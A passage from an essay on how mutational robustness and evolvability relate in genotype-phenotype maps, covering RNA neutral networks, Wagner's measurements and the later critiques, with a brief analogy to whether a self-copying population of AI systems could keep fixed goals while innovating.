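# Robustness and evolvability in living systems, and whether AI minds could keep fixed goals and still innovate

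## Why resisting mutation and producing novelty seem opposed

Robustness and evolvability are properties of living systems, from single molecules to whole organisms. A system is robust to mutation if it keeps working after a change in its heritable information. It is evolvable if such changes can give it new traits that pass to its descendants. Organisms have a good deal of both. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) reports that up to half of the mutations that disable a yeast gene hardly affect the cell's fitness under laboratory conditions. Over time, mutation has also supplied the raw material for eyes, wings and enzymes with new chemical abilities. The two properties seem to exclude each other because a mutation that changes nothing seems unable to produce anything new.

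A similar puzzle in artificial intelligence is whether a large population of AI systems could keep its goals fixed through many rounds of copying and redesign and still find useful innovations. The biological case has exact definitions, which a short molecule is enough to introduce.

### A molecule that folds

RNA is a chain molecule that cells use to carry genetic messages and to do some of their chemistry. Its links come in four kinds, abbreviated A, U, G and C, so a string of letters describes the whole chain. A chain of 30 letters, for example, can fold back on itself because A pairs with U, and G pairs with C or U. Runs of adjacent pairs hold the fold together, while the unpaired loops between them raise its energy. A computer can calculate which pattern of pairs has the lowest energy, and "shape" here means that pattern. Many RNA molecules need the right shape to do their job.

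The molecule's sequence of letters is its genotype, the heritable information, and its shape is its phenotype, the trait the genotype produces. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that links each genotype to its phenotype. For RNA, the physics of folding determines this map. A mutation is a heritable change in the genotype, and the simplest kind swaps one letter for another. Selection is the tendency of some phenotypes to leave more copies than others, for example because molecules of one shape do a job better than those of another.

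Selection acts on the shape, but only the sequence passes to the next generation, so evolution can change a shape only indirectly, through mutations in the sequence. Fontana (2002), in *Modelling ‘evo-devo’ with RNA*, treats folding as a minimal model of this indirect relation and acknowledges that it leaves much out. An animal's body develops through networks of genes that themselves evolve, whereas no RNA sequence encodes the pairing rules. RNA can show how a genotype-phenotype map may behave, but not whether the map of a fly or a tree behaves the same way.

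The most important feature of the RNA map here is that many sequences share a shape. There are about 1.07 billion 30-letter chains that use only G and C, and according to Fontana they fold into just 218,820 shapes, an average of some 4,900 sequences per shape. Some mutations, called neutral mutations, must therefore leave the shape unchanged.

A neutral mutation here is one that preserves the molecule's shape, though it may alter how stable that shape is and can change the effects of later mutations. In one of Fontana's examples, a change from C to G leaves the fold untouched but determines which new fold appears when another letter in the chain changes. Wagner (2005) generalises this definition in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, calling a mutation neutral when it leaves one aspect of a system's function unchanged in a specific environment and genetic background. An older definition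 required a neutral mutation to have no effect on fitness in any environment or alongside any other genes, and he doubts that any mutation meets it. For example, a bacterium with a mutation in a gene for digesting the sugar gluconate may grow well on other sugars but badly when gluconate is the only food. Genetic differences that have no visible effect until the environment or another gene changes are called cryptic variation.

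### Robustness as a fraction

Two sequences are neighbours if they differ in exactly one letter. Each letter of an RNA can change into three others, so a sequence of length *n* has 3*n* neighbours, and the 30-letter chain has 90. Its mutational robustness is the share of those neighbours that keep its shape:

robustness = (neighbours with the same shape) / 3*n*

If 45 of the 90 single-letter changes keep the shape, robustness is 45/90, or 0.5. A value of 0 means every single-letter change alters the shape, and a value of 1 means none does. The glossary in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction. Robustness is a property of a particular sequence, and two sequences with the same shape can have quite different values.

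Measuring robustness as the fraction of mutations that preserve a phenotype only works if each mutation clearly either keeps the phenotype or loses it. For traits like body size, where there is no clear line, de Visser and colleagues suggest treating a trait as more robust the less it varies as new mutations arise. RNA doesn't fit the simple measure exactly either, because a real molecule switches between several folds. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (Martin, 2026) therefore assigns each sequence a set of probabilities over shapes, and robustness becomes the probability that a random mutation conserves the phenotype. Assigning one shape to each sequence is a simplification, but it is still adequate.

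Heat can unfold an RNA, but unlike a mutated molecule, a heated one does not pass the change on to its copies. Environmental robustness is the ability to keep a phenotype through such non-heritable disturbances, and it often accompanies robustness to mutations. Fontana describes two RNA sequences with the same most stable shape. The first, a random sequence, has as many as 1,200 alternative shapes within a small energy margin of that shape. The second, selected for stability, has as few as five, and it also tolerates far more mutations. A mutation often shifts a molecule into a shape it already took occasionally, so a molecule with few alternatives has fewer shapes to fall into.

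De Visser and colleagues think that much of the robustness to mutation in nature could be a by-product of protection against the environment. In typical estimates, the environment causes 100 to 1,000 times as much variation in a trait as one generation's new mutations add. But one kind of robustness does not guarantee another. Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, protects fruit flies from heat and seems to protect them from mutations too, but it does not reduce the small random errors of development that make a fly's left and right sides differ. From here on, "robustness" by itself means robustness to mutation.

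### Two senses of evolvability

Biologists use "evolvability" to mean several things, which causes a fair part of the disagreement about it. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, define it as the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation. Over a few generations, evolvability depends mostly on the variation a population already contains. The puzzle about robustness concerns longer periods, over which mutation has to supply phenotypes that no member of the population has yet.

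In the broad sense, evolvability is the capacity to produce any heritable new phenotype, good or bad. For a single RNA sequence, it is the number of distinct shapes among the sequence's 90 neighbours, excluding the sequence's own shape. These shapes make up its phenotypic neighbourhood, the set of different phenotypes it can reach by one mutation. Wagner (2008) mainly uses this count in *Robustness and evolvability*.

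The strict sense also requires the new phenotype to be useful. *The causes of evolvability and their evolution* (Payne and Wagner, 2019) defines evolvability this way, requiring variation to be adaptive as well as heritable. A system can have plenty of heritable variation without being able to innovate. If mutations make an enzyme work a little faster in some individuals and a little slower in others, and the speed affects survival, natural selection can tune that speed. But as Wagner pointed out in 2005, millions of years of such tuning might never enable the enzyme to catalyse a new reaction that would let the organism live somewhere new.

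People usually care about the strict sense, but it is much harder to measure because a phenotype's usefulness depends on circumstances that may not yet exist. Wagner remarks in the 2008 paper that innovations are obvious only in hindsight. Most of the exact results therefore concern the broad sense. A result about how many new shapes a molecule can reach is relevant to innovation only if more new shapes mean more useful ones, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

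### The argument for a trade-off

With these definitions the apparent contradiction becomes a short argument.

1. A new heritable phenotype arises only when a mutation changes the existing phenotype.
2. The more robust a genotype is, the fewer of its possible mutations change the phenotype, and so the fewer new phenotypes it can reach in one step.
3. What holds for one genotype holds for a population of genotypes that share a phenotype.
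4. Useful phenotypes are some of the new ones, so a population that reaches fewer new phenotypes has fewer chances to reach a useful one.

It follows that a population with a robust phenotype is less evolvable, in both senses.

Premise 1 is true of the RNA model almost by definition. It needs a qualification for organisms, because sexual reproduction can combine old mutations into new traits and a change of environment can expose cryptic variation. In both cases, though, the variation still comes from mutation.

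Premise 2 describes a tendency that rests on a hard arithmetic limit. If a sequence has robustness *r*, only (1 − *r*) × 3*n* of its neighbours have a different shape, so it can reach at most that many new shapes. Martin states this limit for an alphabet of any size and shows that it still holds when each sequence has several possible shapes. For the 30-letter chain, the limit is 45 new shapes at robustness 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and zero at 1. The true number is usually lower because several mutations can lead to the same new shape. A fragile sequence whose neighbours mostly repeat one another's shapes could therefore reach fewer new shapes than a more robust sequence.

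A weaker part of premise 4 is its assumption that robustness suppresses good and bad changes about equally. A mechanism that mainly hid the harmful ones would reduce a population's innovation only a little. But nothing guarantees such a bias, and a mechanism that simply makes a shape more stable cannot distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

The conclusion has had serious defenders. The biologist Conrad Waddington, who called robustness "canalization", used it to explain why adult animals of a species look so alike. On that view, robustness slows adaptation, because when the environment changes and a different phenotype would do better, the population has to overcome its own robustness first. De Visser and colleagues cite simulations in which robustness kept RNA populations stuck in a shape that was not the best available. Wagner's 2005 paper rejects a related argument, that neutral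 mutations cannot contribute to innovation because selection does not act on them, so a robust system, which has more of them, innovates less. He replies that a mutation that is neutral now may matter later.

Later work challenges premise 3, the step from one genotype to a population. The step holds if every member has the same sequence, but members can share a shape while differing in sequence, and then their neighbours differ too. Suppose that ten different sequences share a shape and each has robustness 0.8. Each has only 18 neighbours with a changed shape, but if no two of those shapes coincide, the ten together can reach 180. Ten identical copies of a sequence with robustness 0.5 can reach at most 45. Robustness might be what lets a population become so varied, since it allows sequences to change without losing the shape that keeps them alive. This arithmetic shows only that premise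 3 can fail. Whether it does depends on how far real populations spread and how much their neighbourhoods overlap, which Wagner set out to measure in RNA in 2008.

### The same question about AI minds

A large population of AI minds that copy themselves, learn from experience and design their own successors may want to keep its goals through all three processes while improving its knowledge and methods. Here, a system's goals are what it reliably acts to bring about, regardless of what it says about itself or what its designers intended. Goal drift is an unintended change in those goals. Copying may be the easiest process to protect, since computers already use error correction, which stores data with enough redundancy to detect and repair random faults. Learning and redesign are harder because they are supposed to change the system. As in biology, the concern is that whatever makes the goals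 hard to change may also make everything else hard to change. For example, a population could keep its goals by rejecting every successor unlike itself, but it would then discover very little.

If premise 3 is false of minds as well as molecules, a population of AI systems might avoid the conflict by sharing the same goals, differing in other respects, and together exploring far more than any one could. But in the RNA argument, the shape that robustness protects is also the trait that must change for something to count as novel, so every innovation is also a loss of the old phenotype. In the AI population, the goals would have to stay fixed indefinitely while innovation occurred only in other traits. If robust shapes give populations easier access to new shapes, robustness would help evolvability but could also make the original shape harder to keep.

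## Neutral networks: how a robust trait can border on many others

According to premise 3 of the trade-off argument, what limits one genotype also limits a population of genotypes with the same phenotype. This holds if the genotypes for one phenotype form a tight cluster surrounded by the same few phenotypes, but fails if they stretch in long chains past many different ones. Nobody could examine how genotypes are arranged until computers could predict how large numbers of RNA sequences fold.

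### RNA folding in the 1990s

Schuster, Fontana and two colleagues showed in 1994 that RNA sequences with the same shape tend to be connected by single mutations. Schuster and Fontana (1999), in *Chance and necessity in evolution*, review what this research had found by the end of the decade. All the sequences that fold into one shape make up its neutral set. A neutral network is a part of that set in which a series of single mutations can turn any sequence into any other without losing the shape along the way. Many papers use "neutral network" for the whole set, which is equivalent if the whole set is connected.

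Some shapes have far larger neutral sets than others. Among the 30-letter chains of G and C described earlier, 22,718 shapes are common, meaning that more sequences than average fold into them. These are about a tenth of the shapes, but 93.4% of all sequences fold into them. Sequences with a common shape also have many neutral neighbours, enough for the set to extend across the space of possible sequences in steps of one or at most two letter changes. The sets for different shapes are interwoven, so at least one example of every common shape lies, on average, within about 15 changes of any 100-letter sequence.

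One of Schuster and Fontana's calculations already contains most of the later argument. They generated 2,199 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, a molecule cells use to build proteins, and computed the shape of every single-letter mutant, about 501,000 in all. About 28% of the mutants were still cloverleaves. The other 358,525 folded into 141,907 different shapes. An average sequence had 163 mutants with a changed shape, so it could reach at most 163 new shapes on its own, while the whole sample, a tiny part of the cloverleaf's neutral set, could reach more than 140,000.

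Schuster and Fontana compare the situation to a game on two boards. The player moves a stone on the first board, the genotype, and a hidden mechanism turns each move into a move, or no move, on the second board, the phenotype. Only the second board counts for the score. In neutral drift, the first stone wanders while the second stands still, and each new square on the first board makes different moves possible on the second.

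### Four quantities instead of two

Wagner argued in 2008 that the dispute about robustness and evolvability had run together two levels, the single genotype and the phenotype as a whole. Genotype robustness and genotype evolvability are the two measures already defined for a single sequence. The phenotype has its own pair:

- Phenotype robustness is the average genotype robustness of all genotypes with the phenotype.
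- Phenotype evolvability is the number of different new phenotypes among the neighbours of all those genotypes, counting each new phenotype once.

Phenotype evolvability, too, is evolvability in the broad sense.

A toy map small enough to check by hand shows how the two levels can differ. Let a genotype be a string of four digits, each 0 or 1. There are 16 genotypes, and each has four neighbours. Five genotypes have shape A, two have shape B, and the other nine are divided among shapes C to H. The table lists every genotype with shape A or B.

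| Genotype | Shape | Neighbours with another shape | Robustness | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | A | 1000 (F) | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0001 | A | 0101 (G), 1001 (H) | 2/4 | 2 |
| 0010 | A | 0110 (E), 1010 (D) | 2/4 | 2 |
| 0011 | A | 0111 (E), 1011 (D) | 2/4 | 2 |
| 0100 | A | 0101 (G), 0110 (E), 1100 (C) | 1/4 | 3 |
| 1110 | B | 0110 (E), 1010 (D), 1100 (C) | 1/4 | 3 |
| 1111 | B | 0111 (E), 1011 (D), 1101 (C) | 1/4 | 3 |

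Across the rows, the more robust a genotype is, the fewer new shapes it can reach. The relationship reverses for whole shapes. Shape A has an average robustness of 0.5 and borders on six shapes, C to H. Shape B has an average robustness of 0.25 and borders on only three, because its two genotypes border on the same three shapes.

A's advantage depends on having more genotypes and on some variety in the shapes they border on. If 1000, 0101 and 1001 all had the shape E, A would still be twice as robust as B, but it would border only on C, D and E, exactly as B does. So the definitions don't guarantee a positive relation between robustness and evolvability at the level of phenotypes, because that relation depends on how genotypes map to phenotypes.

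### The measurements

Wagner measured the relation for RNA sequences of 30 letters, this time using all four letters. To study single genotypes, he took 75,000 shapes, some about a thousand times as common as others, and used a computer to find one sequence for each. Spearman's rank correlation between robustness and the number of new shapes nearby was −0.64. This measure runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they always rise together. More robust sequences therefore tended to have fewer new shapes nearby, so premise 2 of the trade-off argument, which is about single genotypes, still holds.

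The reason is mostly that robust sequences have fewer changed neighbours. When Wagner divided the number of new shapes by the number of changed neighbours instead of by all 90, the correlation shrank to −0.06, so the changed neighbours of a robust sequence are about as varied as those of a fragile one.

Phenotypes were harder to study, because no computer can list a whole neutral set. There are 4³⁰ sequences, roughly 10¹⁸, and even a shape that turns up once in a million of them has about 10¹² sequences. Wagner therefore took 25,000 of the most common shapes in his sample and found 100 sequences that fold into each. For each shape, he averaged the robustness of those 100 sequences, counted the different new shapes around them, and multiplied that count by the shape's frequency, the share of all sequences that fold into it. This product correlated with robustness at +0.55.

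He explains the change of sign by comparing how much the quantities vary. In his samples the most frequent shape was 1,600 times as frequent as the rarest, whereas the robustness of single sequences varied only 37-fold, from 0.02 to 0.74. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a phenotype's robustness rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the genotype-phenotype maps studied so far. Multiplying the number of sequences in a neutral set by ten therefore adds a fixed amount to robustness, which only modestly reduces the number of new shapes each sequence can mutate into.

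The extra sequences would add nothing if they all bordered on the same shapes, so Wagner also measured the overlap. For each neutral set, he counted the different new shapes around the hundred sequences and divided by the sum of the counts for each sequence. This ratio would be 0.01 if all hundred neighbourhoods were identical and 1 if no two shared a new shape. The median was 0.6, so in this respect RNA is much more like the first version of the toy map than the second.

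### Is the result built into the measure?

The +0.55 correlation is somewhat suspect because Wagner multiplied the number of new shapes by frequency, which itself has a correlation of +0.64 with robustness in the same data. The product will therefore tend to rise with robustness unless the number of new shapes falls steeply. The product also can't be a literal count. Scaling up from a hundred sequences to 10¹² or more would soon give more new shapes than a 30-letter chain can form, because distant parts of a large set must eventually border on the same shapes, which are then counted again. Wagner acknowledges that true evolvability need not grow in proportion to his product. Using ranks deals with that problem, but it doesn't remove frequency from the calculation.

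His simulated populations are better evidence, because in them he counted the new shapes directly. He chose one shape with a frequency of about one in a thousand and another of about one in a million. For each shape he started 20 populations, each with 500 identical copies of a sequence that had that shape. In each generation, every sequence had one letter changed at random. The program then replaced the mutants that had lost the shape with copies of the survivors. After ten generations, the populations with the common shape had on average 2,118 different new shapes within one mutation, and those with the rare shape had 874. The standard errors were 362 and 148, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

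Mutation destroys fewer members of a population with a robust shape, so more separate lineages survive and their sequences spread further apart. Each member has slightly fewer new shapes around it than a member of the fragile population, but the members differ more from one another, so together they have more new shapes around them. Premise 3 therefore fails here for the reason suggested by the earlier arithmetic with ten sequences.

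This comparison may overstate the general effect, because the two shapes differ a thousandfold in frequency. When Wagner repeated the exercise with 4,000 shapes and populations of 100, the correlation between a shape's frequency and the number of new shapes within reach was only 0.27. One mutation per molecule per generation is also a very high rate, so he ran populations of ten with one mutation per hundred copies. In these, a new genotype took over only about once in ten generations. Almost all members of such a population are identical at any moment, so robustness cannot give it a much wider immediate choice of new shapes, but it does let the population move through genotypes faster. Over 10,000 generations, populations with common shapes passed within one mutation of more new shapes in total, with a correlation of about 0.3.

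*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, which studies a simplified model of how proteins fit together, fairly criticises Wagner's argument as being about the static structure of genotype space, without any evolutionary dynamics. The simulated populations only partly answer this criticism. They mutate and spread, but selection only preserves the old shape, and no population ever adopts a new one. Having more shapes within reach is a step towards adapting faster. The general population model in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) covers the remaining steps.

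### The same correlation in random maps

Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, asked whether the correlation has anything to do with biology. They studied the binding of transcription factors, proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA and switch genes on or off. The genotype is a DNA sequence of eight letters, and the phenotype is the factor that binds to it. Payne and Wagner had reported in 2014 that robustness and evolvability are positively correlated in this map too.

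Wei and Zhang began with a map in which phenotypes fall on genotypes entirely at random. Suppose there are *G* genotypes with *m* neighbours each, and *g*ᵢ of them have phenotype *i*. A random neighbour has phenotype *i* with probability *g*ᵢ/*G*, so that is also the expected robustness *R*ᵢ. The *g*ᵢ genotypes have about *m g*ᵢ neighbours between them. Each of these has some other phenotype *j* with probability *g*ⱼ/*G*, so the chance that all of them miss *j* is about exp(−*m g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ/*G*). Replacing *g*ᵢ/*G* with *R*ᵢ gives the share of the other phenotypes that *i* borders on:

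evolvability of *i* ≈ 1 − average over *j* of exp(−*m g*ⱼ *R*ᵢ)

This always rises with *R*ᵢ. For sequences of eight DNA letters, *G* is 65,536 and *m* is 24. If every other phenotype has 100 sequences, a phenotype with 15 sequences borders on about 42% of the others, and one with 150 borders on more than 99%.

Wei and Zhang conclude that the correlation is "mathematical rather than biological". We should therefore expect it in almost any map with distinct phenotypes of unequal size, and we learn little about a particular map by finding it there. In a random map, a phenotype is both robust and evolvable because many genotypes produce it, not because robustness causes evolvability.

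Genotypes with the same phenotype cluster together more in real maps than in random ones, which brings back part of the trade-off. In the mouse data, an average of 81% of the sequences that bind a given factor lie in a single connected network. When Wei and Zhang shuffled the phenotypes among the genotypes, keeping the number of sequences for each factor the same, the figure fell to 1.2%. The real sequences cluster because each letter contributes more or less separately to the strength of binding, so changing one letter of a strong binding sequence usually leaves a sequence that still binds. Clustering gives a sequence more neighbours with the same phenotype and fewer with a different one, which raises robustness and lowers evolvability. Most factors were more robust and less evolvable in the real map than in the shuffled maps.

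The effect of robustness on evolvability therefore depends on where the robustness comes from. A phenotype that is robust because it has more genotypes tends to border on more phenotypes. If the same number of genotypes are clustered more closely, robustness goes up and evolvability goes down. Wagner's correlation compares phenotypes with very different numbers of genotypes, so it mostly reflects the effect of size. Size also outweighs clustering within the real maps. In the mouse map, the rank correlation between phenotype robustness and evolvability was stronger than in any of 100 shuffled versions. Wei and Zhang think this is because even quite small phenotypes in the random maps border on nearly all the others, so extra size makes little difference.

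### Looking for one particular shape

A shape that borders on many others may still take many steps to reach the one an organism needs. Wagner tested this with 37,000 pairs of starting and target shapes. From a sequence with the starting shape, the program changed random letters one at a time, keeping a change only if it left the shape no further from the target, until it reached the target. The number of steps was almost unrelated to the robustness of the starting sequence (a correlation of 0.01). In a separate test of 910 starting shapes, with 100 sequences for each, it did not depend on the shape's average robustness either. Only the target's frequency made a moderate difference, with rare shapes taking longer to find.

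Wagner's explanation is that the search soon leaves its starting shape. The median walk passed through 63 other shapes, whose properties presumably mattered more than those of the first. This is plausible, but he also found that robustness made no clear difference in walks that passed through fewer than five shapes, although there were only 84 of these, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Wei and Zhang used a different search and got a different answer. Their populations of 100 evolved under one favoured phenotype until they had built up genetic diversity. Then the environment changed to favour a new phenotype, and every phenotype except the old and new ones was lethal. Under these conditions, robustness of the old phenotype helped populations find the new one. In the mouse map, the correlation between that robustness and the chance of finding the new phenotype was 0.37 with a limit of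 1,000 generations and 0.49 with a limit of a million.

The two results are compatible. Wei and Zhang's populations could not pass through intermediate phenotypes, so they could find only those that bordered directly on the old one, and the extent of that border was decisive. Wagner's walkers could pass through dozens of shapes. Robustness therefore widens the choice of the next phenotype, but this benefit soon disappears in a long search through many phenotypes.

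### Networks in pieces

The neutral set of an RNA shape is usually not connected, although the discussion so far has treated it as one whole. *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (Schaper, Johnston and Louis, 2011) attributes this to how letters pair. A G–C pair can turn into G–U and then into A–U by single changes, because each of these is a valid pair. It cannot turn into C–G that way without breaking the fold, because changing either letter first leaves two letters that do not pair. Each pair in a shape can therefore belong to one of two groups, with no route of single neutral mutations between them, so a shape with *n* pairs should have a neutral set in at least about 2ⁿ separate pieces. Each piece is a neutral network in the sense used here.

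Schaper and colleagues folded every possible sequence of 15 letters, which gave 431 shapes, excluding the one with no pairs. Their neutral sets broke into 12,526 networks, an average of 29 per shape. Only 19 shapes had a single network. This is consistent with the work of the 1990s, which allowed steps of two changes. When Schaper and colleagues let both letters of a pair change at once, most of the large sets each formed one giant network with some fragments.

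A similar gap exists in the genetic code, in which three-letter RNA words stand for the building blocks of proteins. Serine, one of these building blocks, has six words. Four begin with UC, and the other two are AGU and AGC. No single letter change leads from one group to the other, so a gene can switch groups only by coding for a different building block in between or by changing two letters at once. Serine is the only building block whose words are split like this.

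Wagner's correlation still holds after fragmentation, but at the level of the separate RNA networks, where robustness and evolvability have a correlation of 0.81. A population can directly reach only the new shapes that border its own network. On average, a single network borders on 42% of the new shapes that border on any part of the neutral set. For the large networks of common shapes, the figure is 76%. Only 14% of the new shapes border on every one of a shape's networks. Two populations with the same shape can thus have quite different futures, depending on which network they happened to inherit, and the shape alone doesn't reveal which one that is. A sample of 20-letter sequences suggests that the differences grow with length.

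Fragmentation is less serious for large populations that mutate often, because they can cross the gaps by making two changes at once. For a small population with rare mutations, Wagner's figure for a whole phenotype is an upper limit, and the population may fall well short of it.

### Mayer and Hansen's objection

Wagner subtitled his paper "a paradox resolved", but Mayer and Hansen (2017) subtitled theirs, *Evolvability and robustness*, "a paradox restored". They generated many random maps from genotypes to phenotypes, both represented as strings of yes-or-no values. Within a single map, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was mostly positive, as Wagner and later Wei and Zhang found. But across maps, average robustness was negatively correlated with average evolvability.

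They read this as a difference between states and characters. A character is a feature that comes in different versions, like flower colour, and its states are those versions, like red and white. Within one character, the more robust states should be more evolvable, but when different characters are compared, the more robust ones should be less evolvable.

The four-digit genotypes illustrate how both can be true. Suppose one character depends only on the first digit. It has two states, three mutations in four leave it unchanged (a robustness of 0.75), and each state borders on one other (an evolvability of 1). A second character depends on the first three digits. It has eight states, one mutation in four leaves it unchanged (a robustness of 0.25), and each state borders on three others (an evolvability of 3). A character that depends on little of the genotype is robust because most mutations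 don't affect it, but for the same reason mutation can produce few alternatives when conditions change.

The relevant comparison depends on the question. If we want to know which of two RNA shapes has more new shapes around it, we compare states, and Wagner's result applies. But if a lineage acquires a mechanism that protects a trait from mutation, as the protein Hsp90 seems to do in fruit flies, the map itself changes, and the question becomes whether the trait is more or less evolvable under the new map than under the old one. This is much closer to Mayer and Hansen's comparison between maps, and we can't infer the answer from a positive correlation between states. Waddington's successors worried about this version of the question, because they had buffering mechanisms in mind.

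In the second part of the objection, Mayer and Hansen argue that the relation also tends to be negative when a trait can be ranked or measured, as with small, medium and large, or height in centimetres. This is partly because mutations shift a robust height only slightly. If evolvability means how much heritable variation mutations can produce, a robust height is less evolvable almost by definition. The idea of a neutral set also fits such traits poorly, because two genotypes seldom produce exactly the same height. Mayer and Hansen conclude that Wagner's idea rests on "strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions".

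Two later pieces of work bear on that conclusion but do not overturn it. Regulatory DNA is a good test because biologists can treat its phenotype as a category (whether a stretch of DNA binds a factor) or as a quantity (how active the gene then is). *Long-term evolution of regulatory DNA sequences. Part 2* (Mascolo, Borbély and colleagues, 2026), a review of theory on the subject, describes an S-shaped relation between the strength of binding and how fully the factor occupies the site. When the factor is plentiful, a site with one or two wrong letters is still almost fully occupied, so gene activity hardly changes. A measured trait can therefore have flat stretches that work much like neutral networks. On the steep part of the curve, small changes in the DNA raise or lower gene activity. Mascolo and colleagues call this capacity "tunability" and treat it as separate from evolvability in the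 yes-or-no sense. They say that both robustness and evolvability depend on context.

Part of Wagner's picture still holds for measured traits because of the flat stretches, but selection has little to adjust on those stretches. Wei and Zhang's account of binding supports this. They count all the sequences that bind a factor as one phenotype, although some bind much more strongly than others, and they note that selection could hardly improve binding if the weak and strong sequences were not connected. Selection can therefore act on variation that counts as neutral when binding is scored only as yes or no.

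The other work is a doctoral thesis by Christine Syrowatka, who had published as Mayer. In *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, she uses two mathematical models to compare maps with different scales of measurement, and concludes that the relation between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms that shape the map. This claim is milder than saying the paradox is back, and it fits the evidence better. The narrower objection is that Wagner's result covers the states of a single character with distinct categories and does not automatically extend beyond that. This seems to me right in substance, since nothing in the RNA or transcription factor results contradicts it.

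### Gene circuits and other maps

In 2008 Wagner asked how far the result would generalise, and named gene circuits as a test. A gene circuit is a group of genes that switch one another on and off. Its genotype is the wiring, or which gene acts on which, and its phenotype is the resulting pattern of activity. Wagner cites 2007 work on model circuits by Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner as a sign that vastly more wirings can produce some patterns than others. His explanation for RNA depends on the same kind of difference in how many genotypes produce each phenotype. He left open whether robust patterns are also more evolvable.

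Working gene circuits can also be divided into separate neutral networks. Schaper and colleagues cite Boldhaus and Klemm's model of the genes that control cell division in yeast, in which working circuits form nearly half a billion separate networks, each containing more than 10²⁴ wirings. Yeast's actual circuit belongs to one of the smaller networks. However, the mutations in the model were abstract changes to the wiring, and nobody yet knows whether realistic mutations would leave the same gaps between networks.

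Elsewhere the positive correlation is common but not universal. It appears in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that a program by Richard Dawkins draws from a short list of numerical genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* traces it to positions in the genotype that do not affect a given figure, where neutral changes can accumulate. Martin reports a clear positive trend for RNA even when each sequence has several possible shapes. In a model of self-assembling tiles, the trend was positive in a system of three tiles but unclear in a system of two, which may be too small to show one. A simplified model of protein folding showed essentially no trend, because every phenotype already bordered on nearly as many others as possible.

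That last case is what we would expect near the ceiling from Wei and Zhang's formula. Nearly all the listed maps assign phenotypes to distinct categories, and a random map with categories of unequal size gives the same correlation. Their agreement is good evidence that the effect is common in maps of this kind, but much weaker evidence about traits that vary by degrees, such as growth or behaviour.

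### Paths that exist and paths that populations take

Wide borders may also help a population reach fitter phenotypes over many steps. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis that treats each neutral network as a single point, linked to the phenotypes on its border. A network is a dead end if it is fitter than all the others it borders on. If fitness is assigned to phenotypes at random, a network that borders on *e* others has a 1/(*e* + 1) chance of being a dead end. In the toy map, that chance is 1/7 for shape A, which has six borders, and 1/4 for shape B, which has three. More evolvable networks are therefore less likely to trap a population below the best phenotype. Using three biologically realistic maps and random fitness values, Greenbury and colleagues found in 2022 that paths of neutral and improving steps from one phenotype to a much fitter one were common.

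A population may not follow a path on the map even when one exists. Large networks can delay a population because there is so much of them to wander through. In the biomorph map, 32% of simulated walks were still wandering when the experimenter stopped them after a million steps, and the other 68% ended on a phenotype that was fitter than its neighbours but not necessarily the best. Very few reached the target, although paths to it existed. Common phenotypes also tend to turn up first. Schaper and Louis found in 2014 that simulated populations discovered frequent RNA shapes orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones, and that a frequent shape could take over a population even when a fitter but rarer one was within reach. This limits evolvability in the strict sense, because a robust phenotype may border on the useful one and on many others, and the population may well go to one of the others.

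Another question is where on a network a population settles. Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026), in *Global geometry of the genotype–phenotype map illuminates a trade-off*, studied penetrance, the probability that a genotype produces a given phenotype despite random disturbances inside the cell. Their model has six genes that are each on or off, and a genotype specifies, for each of the 15 pairs, whether the two genes tend to agree or differ. This gives 32,768 genotypes, few enough to calculate the probability of every phenotype for each. The environment sets a target for three of the six genes, and a genotype's fitness is its probability of meeting that target.

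Genotypes with high penetrance lay deep inside the region of high fitness, where most mutations do no harm. Those with lower penetrance lay near its edge, closer to genotypes that would do well in a different environment. When Ikeda and colleagues simulated evolution in a constant environment, stronger noise favoured genotypes deep inside the region. Frequent environmental changes favoured those near the edge, although their phenotypes were less reliable.

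This is consistent with Wagner's result for phenotypes, because it compares genotypes that are all fit in the same environment, and Wagner also found a trade-off among single genotypes. But it shows a drawback that the phenotype-level count leaves out. Wagner notes that even without noise, large populations with high mutation rates gather over time in the more robust parts of a network. In the toy map, such a population would tend to collect around 0000, which borders on one new shape, and seldom visit 0100, which borders on three.

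## When robustness speeds adaptation and when it slows it

A population produces a useful new phenotype when a member in the right part of the neutral network undergoes the right mutation. The number of phenotypes bordering the network is therefore not enough to predict how soon this will happen. Draghi and colleagues calculated how long it takes on average, using a model that leaves out the chemistry of any particular molecule.

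### A model with five numbers

The model has five parameters:

- *N* is the number of individuals in the population.
- *μ* is the probability that an offspring carries a mutation.
- *q* is robustness, the probability that a mutation is neutral.
- *K* is the number of phenotypes in the phenotypic neighbourhood of each genotype.
- *P* is the number of alternative phenotypes in all.

At each step a random individual produces one offspring, which replaces another individual. If the offspring has a non-neutral mutation, it gets one of the *K* phenotypes in its parent's neighbourhood. If it has a neutral mutation, it keeps the old phenotype but gets a new neighbourhood of *K* phenotypes, drawn at random from the *P* alternatives. At first all the alternatives are lethal, so the population accumulates only neutral genotypes. Then the environment changes, and one of the *P* phenotypes becomes the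 fittest. Draghi and colleagues measure how long it takes for the first individual with that phenotype to appear. This measures evolvability in the strict sense, but not whether the new phenotype then spreads.

They call an individual adaptable if the useful phenotype is in its neighbourhood, which has a probability of *K*/*P* for each new genotype. Robustness affects the waiting time through two quantities:

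new adaptable genotypes per generation = *N μ q K*/*P*

chance that an offspring of an adaptable parent has the useful phenotype = *μ*(1 − *q*)/*K*

More robustness increases the number of individuals one mutation away from the useful phenotype, but makes each of them less likely to mutate to it. The table gives both quantities for a population of 10,000 with a mutation rate of 0.001, *K* = 5 and *P* = 100.

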